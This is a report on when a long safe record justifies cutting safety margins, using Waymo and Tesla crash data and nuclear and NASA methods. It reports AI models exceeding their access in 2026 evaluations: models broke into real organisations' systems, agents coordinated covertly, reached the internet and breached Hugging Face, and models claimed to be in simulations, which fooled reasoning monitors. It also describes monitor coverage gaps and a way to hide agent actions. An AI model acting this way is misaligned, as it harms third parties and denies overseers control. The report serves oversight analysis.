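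Several features of the service make the comparison more favourable to Waymo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that its driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Quartz (2026) adds that they drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is empty. The airbag figures fell by the same 82 per cent, which suggests that empty cars explain little of the improvement.

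Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human drivers includes people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo can partly answer this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, on which it worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises summary figures because they can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and minor incidents.

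Waymo's cars can still request information from a remote employee in confusing situations. Their record shows how well they perform with that help available, so it could not by itself justify cutting the remote staff.

### What the record leaves open about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate figure for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. This is a rough guide because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

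At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. Neither Waymo appears to have caused the crash, but the comparison counts deaths regardless of fault, for Waymo and human drivers alike. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 43 per cent chance of two deaths or fewer over this distance. With two deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about twice the human rate.

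If nobody else died, Waymo would pass the 95 per cent test at about 580 million miles. It added about 50 million in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would need another year and a half.

There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths already. Speeding, drink and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and Waymo designs its cars to avoid all three. Its engineers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the original crashes came from human mistakes, so the simulations cannot show how often software would kill someone through a mistake that human drivers rarely make, as Uber's did in Tempe.

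Some mistakes of that kind have led to recalls. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates and chains. That autumn its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo issued another recall in December. Nobody was hurt in the Austin cases, so they do not count as injury crashes, but they were near misses in which luck, rather than a safety margin, may have prevented injuries.

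In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. According to The Verge Today, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to 6 before impact, and the child reported only minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation. The crash counts as one injury in the statistics, but investigators can also ask whether a careful driver would have slowed earlier near a school.

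### How Tesla removed its monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering rides in a few cars with no employee on board, but most of the fleet still had one.

Starting with a few cars is sensible because it limits the harm if the decision is wrong. But Tesla had published little that would let anyone else judge the decision. In October 2025 it told investors that its Austin cars had driven more than a quarter of a million miles. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for Austin, that distance would produce 0.04 crashes with a serious injury, so even a record with no crashes would have been almost no evidence of how often Tesla's cars have crashes that serious. A log of how often the monitors stepped in, and what would have happened if they hadn't, would have been useful evidence,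 but Tesla had not released one.

In late 2025 Tesla claimed that customers' cars using its driver-assistance system traveled about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Those cars had a driver who was supposed to be watching the road, so the figure measures the software and the driver together and can't show how the software would perform alone.

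Outsiders could not settle the matter with later data either. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential. In July 2026 IIHS said that only Waymo had volunteered its driverless mileage, which made it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, from October 2026, compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show how often crashes happen. Its data also end in 2024, before Tesla's service began.

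### When some crashes have occurred

Kalra and Paddock's method leaves out anything an assessor knows about a car before it drives. Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to include it. In their example, a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor states, before the cars drive, how confident she is that it has succeeded. She also assumes that no car can have a fatality rate below one death per quadrillion miles, because a tyre or an engine may always fail.

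Their formula also covers records that include deaths. The table gives the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence that a car is no deadlier than a human driver. The figures for one death come from applying the two methods to that case.

| Method | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock's | 275 million miles | 435 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% confident beforehand | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
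| Conservative Bayesian, 10% confident beforehand | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

Driving 69 million miles without a death raises the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 95 per cent, because a car as deadly as a human driver would have a 47 per cent chance of doing the same.

One death increases the required mileage more than twentyfold because the assessor hasn't said how much safer than its target the car could be. Her 90 per cent confidence that it meets the target could all be confidence in a nearly perfect car that kills once in a quadrillion miles. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so after one she has to suspect that the car is no better than a human driver. If she could defend the belief that the car is at most ten times better than its target, the requirement would fall to about 700 million miles.

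These calculations assume that the assessor knows what went wrong each time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when she does not. It considers software that checks a car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The software can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. In the paper's example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind, but a coarser log would show only that there were four failures in total. If 200 of the decisions involved real danger, the software missed 1 danger in 100, but an assessor with the coarser log could not rule out that it missed four, or 1 in 50.

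Their August 2026 paper finds that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to be cautious. More detailed logs help, but when the software brakes and nothing happens, they can't show whether the car would have crashed otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct the event in simulation. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes that these reconstructions are correct.

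Waymo's figures have a smaller uncertainty of this kind, because the company takes the severity of the worst crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95 to 90 per cent. The conclusion about injuries would still hold, but three extra deaths would completely change the result for deaths.

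### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

Waymo cites RAND research to argue against waiting until the technology is perfect. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled the choice between introducing self-driving cars when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers and waiting until they were nearly perfect. Early introduction saved more lives in most of their scenarios, partly because cars on the road improve with experience.

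Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars took over 1 per cent of those miles and killed 80 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers do, they would save about 260 lives a year. Requiring proof of a lower death rate before allowing any driverless miles would be self-defeating, because the proof can only come from those miles.

The immediate stakes are smaller for today's fleet. Waymo's cars drive 200 million miles a year, replacing driving that would cause about 40 serious crashes and two deaths. Stopping them for a year would probably lead to most of those crashes. But most of the lives at stake in RAND's argument depend on how soon much larger fleets arrive.

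The argument also depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers, and each company has to show this for its own cars. Waymo has done so for injuries on city streets. Uber's cars in 2018 were far below that standard, and Waymo's record is not evidence about the safety of Tesla's software. Companies also often have options that the argument leaves out. A company can keep its supervisor for another six months while it continues testing the same car, and the delay leads to more deaths only if it holds back a service that would have been safer.

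Unlike human drivers, a fleet can also acquire the same fault in thousands of cars overnight through a bad update. This is a reason to expand in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a way to do this, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The company starts with a small amount of driving, uses conservative Bayesian bounds to limit the risk in the next stretch, and expands as safe miles accumulate.

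Waymo's human benchmarks suggest how long the stages might be. A company whose cars had no injury crashes would need about 800,000 driverless miles to show that they cause no more of these crashes than human drivers do. Fifty cars each driving 1,000 miles a week would cover that distance in 16 weeks. The same test for serious crashes takes 14 million miles, which would take those fifty cars nearly five and a half years. Before it removes the supervisor, the company has only supervised driving, simulation and tests to go on, so its decision rests mainly on how often the supervisor was needed and whether the tests included the situations in which a car could kill someone.

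## What did AI developers' clean records leave out before the incidents of 2026?

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests seemed to have a clean record until July 2026, when the company learned that its models had broken into other organisations' computers in three cases, the earliest in April. An AI model can do this without anybody noticing, including the victim, whereas a self-driving company can hardly overlook a serious crash, because it leaves wreckage and usually a police report.

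### Three incidents found in a day

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

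When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, it attacked a real company with the same name. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

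Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the three incidents, and neither had the two victims Anthropic could reach. Anthropic started looking on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident two days earlier, and it found all three by the next day. The evidence had been in its logs for up to three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

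Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If the sample had been 1 transcript in 100, the chance of including at least one of the six runs involved in the incidents would have been 6 per cent. At 1 in 10, it would have been 47 per cent, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

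### What a clean record proves when incidents can go unseen

Let s be the chance that somebody notices an incident. As with the pressure sensors whose customers reported only one dangerous failure in five, n apparently clean runs count as only n × s runs of evidence, so the zero-failure bound is

3/(n × s)

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July. The table shows the bound that the same number of apparently clean runs would put on the incident rate, given different chances of noticing an incident.

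| Chance of noticing an incident | Zero-failure bound on incidents per run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 47,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 23,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1% | 1 in 470 |
| 0% | no bound |

Before the review, someone who took the record at face value would have used the first row. But the transcripts contained six break-ins, or 1 in 23,500 runs, twice the bound in that row. Although four of the six hit the same company in the same exercise and so were not independent, the true number was still far from zero.

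An assessor rarely knows s, the probability that monitoring would notice a break-in, and even modest doubt about it limits how much a long clean record can reassure her. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that break-ins never happen and that they happen once in 10,000 runs. She is 90 per cent sure that her company's monitoring would notice every break-in, and sees a 10 per cent chance that it would notice none. After 141,006 runs with nothing reported, the probability that break-ins happen falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. Another million clean runs would leave it there, because a company whose monitoring notices nothing would have the same clean record whether or not break-ins happened. The same record also raises the probability that the monitoring would miss every break-in from 10 to 18 per cent.

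She could learn more by having her colleagues stage one harmless break-in. If the monitoring detects it, she can rule out the possibility that the monitoring misses every incident. Given her existing record, the probability of the danger is then close to zero.

### The search for a fourth incident

Anthropic chose to search more widely. In a later assessment, it explains that the AI agent it had used to collect the first 141,000 or so transcripts had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company found this set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of the missing transcripts recorded a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

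That break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. During that time, Anthropic published its February risk report on Opus 4.6, which relied partly on the absence of warning signs from earlier models. The January incident does not refute the report's conclusion, since Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases. But when Anthropic wrote the report, it knew less about how its models had behaved than it had reason to think.

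Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for traces of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

The chance that this search would miss an incident is hard to estimate. It found four out of four incidents, which gives a zero-failure bound of 53 per cent on the chance of a miss, but Anthropic already knew about those four when it designed the search. However, a public address in a log is difficult to overlook, so the first stage's chance of a miss was probably well below 53 per cent.

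The 481 million transcripts are also a poor measure of exposure, because most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anything real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models always said before acting that they thought the environment was simulated. Still, the results suggest that the record was clean mainly because models rarely had an open connection, and that a model that found one could easily do harm.

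In July Anthropic noted that its newest model, a research model, had behaved best because it stopped the attack by itself, and took this as a reason for cautious optimism. Its researchers later restarted the model from several points in the same transcript, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack. The model may have stopped the first time by luck, which no one could tell from a single good result.

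Some monitors are also most likely to miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. A company that used only the first kind could record many minor incidents and wrongly conclude that there were no serious ones.

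Outsiders could not have solved the problem by pooling several companies' records. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises that Irregular had built, and OpenAI reports that a misconfigured environment at Irregular gave its models internet access too. The two companies' clean records would have seemed to support each other, even though both depended on the same partner and shared a weakness.

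### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, although they were supposed to be working separately. They also found ways to reach the internet. An internal team observed both behaviours in late May, but the people who led the company's later response did not know how significant they were. About a month later, on-call staff decided that an evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

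On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took the server down. The security team opened an incident, closed a weakness it knew about and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the messages. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public.

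The outage was a near miss that came to light by luck. The security team fixed the fault it could see, but nobody with the authority to stop the evaluations connected the outage with what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, it now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

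Before the attack, OpenAI ran monitors on its models' reasoning during many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. It later tested its current monitors and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That result may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour.

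### Monitoring most of the traffic

Two outside researchers, one from METR and the other from Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they could read the company's internal code and documents and that they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI improved it.

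CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75 to 94 per cent of certain internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives the figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as 99.2 per cent.

These gaps in coverage matter because the risk of a break-in is not spread evenly over the traffic. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these evaluations could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. If the risk were even, the gaps would hardly matter, since coverage of 75 per cent would raise the zero-failure bound by a third and coverage of 94 per cent by about 6 per cent.

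Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks, of which 990,000 are routine coding and 10,000 are hacking tests. A model attempts a break-in on 1 coding task in 100,000 and on 1 hacking test in 1,000, which makes about 10 attempts in each group. Monitors that cover all the coding tasks and none of the hacking tests would cover 99 per cent of the tasks but only about half of the attempts.

The gaps matter more if an agent can create them. The two researchers found a method that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They did not report that any agent had used it. If one did, its misbehaviour and the failure to detect it would have the same cause, so the average detection rate would be a poor guide to how often such misbehaviour is caught.

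OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details.

### Two pauses and a restart

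After the July attack, OpenAI stopped some of its models' work and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this in August, citing both the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack alone.

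Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might be that capable. The margin formula supports increasing the safety margin because of this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that a model could cause 100 times the usual loss. The expected loss is then about 26 times the usual one, which justifies adding more than three units of margin, even though the model is probably ordinary. If tests later show that it is ordinary, the formula supports removing those units. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent overhead to the computing it covers, so it is worth finding out whether the model is ordinary.

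In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training for a second time. News reports disagree about the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which would be 20 September. NDTV's date may be missing a digit. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that the pause came soon after news that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks.

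OpenAI based its case for restarting training on testing rather than on 11 quiet days. It had cut off internet access for training and, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes, set teams of agents to break out of the new environment. The agents found unknown flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before training resumed. A search that finds flaws is more convincing than one that finds nothing, because it shows that the searchers can find them, but it can't show how many are left. OpenAI claimed only that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

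OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Like Anthropic, it learned much of what its agents had done long after the events.

### Cut, never built or outgrown

The companies' own accounts of these incidents mostly don't describe the pattern of fine-tuning that critics of trimmed margins might expect, in which each success leads to another cut.

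| Case | What happened to the margin | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The company relied on one layer of defence and mostly checked samples afterwards | Never built, and partly outgrown |
| Anthropic's training environments | New environments arrived faster than the company could check them | Outgrown |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | The company used monitors elsewhere but not here | Never built |
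| OpenAI's isolated test machines | The company had tested them, but agents found unknown flaws | Outgrown |
| OpenAI's signs in May | Staff saw them, but the company did not act on them | Failure to respond |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | The company withdrew it in February | Cut, because of competition |

A safety margin can become too small even if nobody reduces it. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 40 exercises. By 2026 its models were far more capable, and a fictional exercise that once looked harmless could lead to a real attack. If more capable models raise the expected loss tenfold, the best margin grows by 2.3 units. A company that keeps its old margin is then as underprotected as one that cut 2.3 units from the right margin.

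Anthropic was adding safety margins elsewhere during the same months. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because its checks were falling behind. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and reinstated those only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company says this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. That looks more like a mistake about where the danger lay than a general drop in caution.

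The clearest hint of complacency comes from the training environments. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use for longer. But overwork could also explain this mistake, and Anthropic says the number of problems had outgrown its capacity to fix them.

These accounts cannot fully rule out complacency, because the companies wrote them about themselves. A decision not to build a safeguard also leaves less evidence than a decision to remove one. Years without a known incident may be why nobody checked whether the test environments were sealed. But the documents do not show this, and a misunderstanding between two companies is enough to explain the open connection.

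### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic reduced its safety margin when it changed its policy in February 2026. Semafor reports that the company had promised to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. It replaced that promise with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to keep such a promise alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down by itself without action from regulators.

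In these accounts, people at Anthropic defend the change by arguing that one company's pause would do little good if its rivals continued. None of them defends it by saying that earlier models had caused no harm. Their argument could be true however dangerous the models were, so neither a clean record nor the discovery of the incidents settles it. modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. The article also cites Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who says that the pressure was real but does not think that it led the company to unreasonable decisions.

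Other developers made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reviewed nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. WBUR covered the review in July in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

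The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. The grades are therefore open to dispute, but anyone can check the changed pledges against the companies' published policies.

The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey, with a cut-off of 3 June. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. About a week before the cut-off, OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Two of Anthropic's break-ins, in January and April, had also happened by then. The reviewers could grade what companies had promised and published, but not incidents the companies had not recognised or disclosed.

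### When users stop approving every step

People who use AI agents decide for themselves how closely to supervise them. A new user may approve each command at first, then, after 200 sessions without trouble, let the agent work by itself and look only at the result. If those sessions are her only reason for the change, her evidence is weak, because the zero-failure bound is 1.5 per cent per session, and higher if she would have missed some of the harm.

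The same change could also have a more favourable explanation. With experience, she may have learned which tasks go wrong and when to interrupt, so that she prevents more harm while approving fewer commands. Automatic checks can also replace her approval. Suppose she read only 1 command in 5 before approving it, and so could stop at most 20 per cent of the harmful ones. A classifier that blocks 60 per cent would let through at most half as many. Anthropic found that the classifiers it offers for this purpose would have blocked two of its three main incidents, but three cases are too few to estimate how much they would stop in ordinary use.

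A developer can't distinguish a careless user from a skilled one by counting approvals. To tell them apart, the developer could, with users' consent, insert harmless but clearly wrong commands into some sessions and compare how many of those commands new and experienced users stop.

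## What would separate justified recalibration from complacency?

Careful and careless organisations can both shorten a test after a long safe record. An outsider can often tell them apart by asking for evidence that only a careful one is likely to have.

### Seven questions to ask about a cut

*Did the organisation say in advance what evidence would justify the cut?* If it didn't, it can pick whichever stretch of its record looks best. Suppose 1 release in 20 causes an incident. Forty releases chosen in advance have a 13 per cent chance of having no incidents. An organisation that can choose any 40 consecutive releases from its last 100 has a 49 per cent chance of finding a run with no incidents.

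*Is the record long enough to show that failures are rarer than the break-even rate?* The break-even rate is the cost of the margin per run divided by the loss the margin would prevent in a failure. An organisation that can't name this rate hasn't worked out how long its record needs to be.

*Would anyone have noticed a failure, or an event that used part of the safety margin?* An outsider can ask for the log of events that used the margin and for the results of a drill with planted faults. They can then discount the safety record by the share of planted faults that staff missed.

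*Is the system the same?* The organisation should list its versions and operating conditions, and count only past operation that resembles what it plans to do next. The clean record of Ariane 4's software, for example, covered only the speeds at which Ariane 4 flew.

*Is the cut small and reversible, with a restoration rule?* A restoration rule states in advance when the margin will be put back. It works best when it is based on events more frequent than accidents. Suppose a cut raises the accident rate from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 1,000, and there are 20 minor faults for every accident. A rule that restores the margin after three minor faults in the first 200 runs has a 76 per cent chance of being triggered. The chance of an accident in those runs is 18 per cent. If the cut had done no harm, the rule would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being triggered.

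*Does someone with no stake in the saving make the decision?* Every risk estimate involves judgement, for instance about which releases are comparable. If an assessor makes five such judgements and each lowers the estimate by 20 per cent, the final estimate is about a third of what it should be, even though no single judgement looks dishonest.

One test is whether bad news would have led the organisation to raise the margin. If it treats a quiet year as proof that the margin is unnecessary, and a near miss as proof that the system is safe, then no evidence could persuade it to add margin. Its past response to bad news is a good guide. The FAA reduced how far some Boeing 787s could fly from a diversion airport when their engines developed a fault, whereas NASA kept flying the Shuttle after finding damaged seals.

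Reducing a safety margin doesn't always require good answers to all seven questions. For example, an owner who has emptied a solvent store can justify removing its sprinklers without citing a safe record. But when a safe record is the main argument for the reduction, a bad answer to even one question can defeat that argument.

### How a nuclear regulator limits cuts

Operators of American nuclear plants can use a risk calculation as part of their case for relaxing a requirement. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also called Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes what the agency's staff will accept and sets out five principles. The change should comply with the regulations unless the operator is requesting an exemption. It should be consistent with defence in depth, the use of several successive layers of protection, and should leave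 sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk should be small, and the operator should monitor the effects of the change.

The guide gives numbers for "small":

| Added chance of core damage per reactor-year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, normally without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
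| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

All these limits are ten times stricter for accidents that quickly release large amounts of radioactive material. The limits are approximate, and reviewers examine a proposal more closely as it approaches them.

A clean record can't show that a plant meets such limits. Ruling out an accident rate above 1 in a million per reactor-year at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 million reactor-years without an accident, about 200 times what the world's reactors had accumulated by 2012. Operators therefore have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and show that the result holds under other reasonable assumptions.

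The calculation will still leave things out. The NRC says that nobody can yet explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects the risk. This is one reason to require defence in depth as well as a low calculated risk. The guide describes four layers: a design that avoids trouble, equipment that prevents core damage, a containment, and measures to protect the public, such as evacuation. A plant should keep a reasonable balance among them and should not rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. A calculation showing that core damage was extremely unlikely would therefore not by itself justify removing the containment.

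The NRC could have let plants drop every measure not essential for adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry.

After a requirement is relaxed, the plant should be able to detect equipment getting worse before safety suffers. If the evidence is uncertain, the NRC expects the plant to introduce the change in phases. Real emergencies are rare, so the plant can use the closest evidence it has, such as actual demands on its emergency generators. When equipment falls short, the plant should find the cause and correct it. This approach is looser than a restoration rule, which would set in advance when the old requirement returns.

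Under the guide, plants should also look for requirements to tighten, so that they don't use risk calculations only to remove margins. But the guide covers only changes that need the NRC's approval, and plants can make some other changes without it. In June 2026, the NRC accepted a risk-informed method as an alternative to the usual criteria for evaluating changes to a plant (Federal Register, 2026).

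### NASA's reserve for unknown risks

Engineers routinely include a reserve in a project's budget because early cost estimates are usually too low. The Space Shuttle programme cost more than four times its first estimate. In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues propose a similar reserve for unrecognised or underestimated risks.

They express the reserve as a multiple of the known risk. If the highest acceptable total risk is T and the reserve is k times the known risk, then the calculated risk should be no higher than

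T / (1 + k)

With a limit of 1 in 100 and a reserve of 4, a new spacecraft would need a calculated risk of 1 in 500 or less. The reserve, k, was estimated mainly by comparing the early failure rates of past launchers with the part of those rates that known risks explained.

| Reserve (k) | When it applies | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same or an equivalent system has completed at least 125 flights or other cycles, and its risk has clearly levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
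| About 1 | New system with little time pressure and no significantly new technology; safety comes before cost | Early Delta flights |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety comes before cost and schedule | Early Shuttle flights, if NASA had already made its later improvements |
| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure; cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | Early Shuttle flights |
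| Up to 9 | New technology and extreme time pressure; cost or schedule comes well before safety | Early Soyuz flights |

The reserve may shrink as operators discover and correct hidden problems. If the risk keeps halving every 40 flights, as it did in the early launcher programmes, a reserve of 4 would still be about 0.5 after 125 flights, so dropping it to zero is slightly too lenient. The risk can also rise again. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent. A reserve based only on the number of flights since the first launch would not have reflected this increase, so an organisation should restore some of the reserve after a significant change.

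These multiples are rough, because most of the data come from spaceflight and different ways of estimating a launcher's early failure rate gave quite different answers. The multiples also depend on a thorough calculation of the known risks, which AI developers do not yet have. For an AI company, the reserve is more useful for checking whether a decision would still be sound if a risk had been badly underestimated.

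### How fast to proceed

Two economic models cover how quickly people should adopt something that may prove dangerous. Their conclusions differ, largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether people can reverse the adoption.

Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, compare a safe machine with known running costs and a risky machine of unknown quality. In the simplest case, a good risky machine costs nothing and never breaks down, while a bad one breaks down at random, at a known average rate. Users notice every breakdown and can switch machines at any time. A user who tries the risky machine should keep using it until it breaks down once, then switch to the safe one for good. For a single user, it is worth trying only if the probability that it is bad is below

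(r + λ)s / ((rh + s)λ)

Here s is the running cost of the safe machine, λ the breakdown rate of a bad one, h the cost of a breakdown, and r the rate at which the user discounts future costs.

The safe machine can represent operating with a margin, and the risky machine operating without one. Suppose the margin costs $1 million a year, a bad machine breaks down once every two years on average, and the discount rate r is 5 per cent. If a breakdown costs $10 million, the user should try the risky machine unless the probability that it is bad exceeds 73 per cent. The cutoff is this high because the user will pay for at most one breakdown, whereas a good machine would save money for ever. If a breakdown costs $1 billion, the cutoff falls to 2.2 per cent.

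Firms can also learn from each other. After suspected lithium-ion battery fires on Boeing 787s, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350. In the model, each firm is more willing to try the risky machine when there are other users, because its own clean results may encourage them to try it too, and it can then learn from their results.

The advice to carry on until a breakdown assumes that people can notice the breakdown, withstand it and then stop. An AI model's unnoticed break-in fails the first condition, and a catastrophe may fail the other two.

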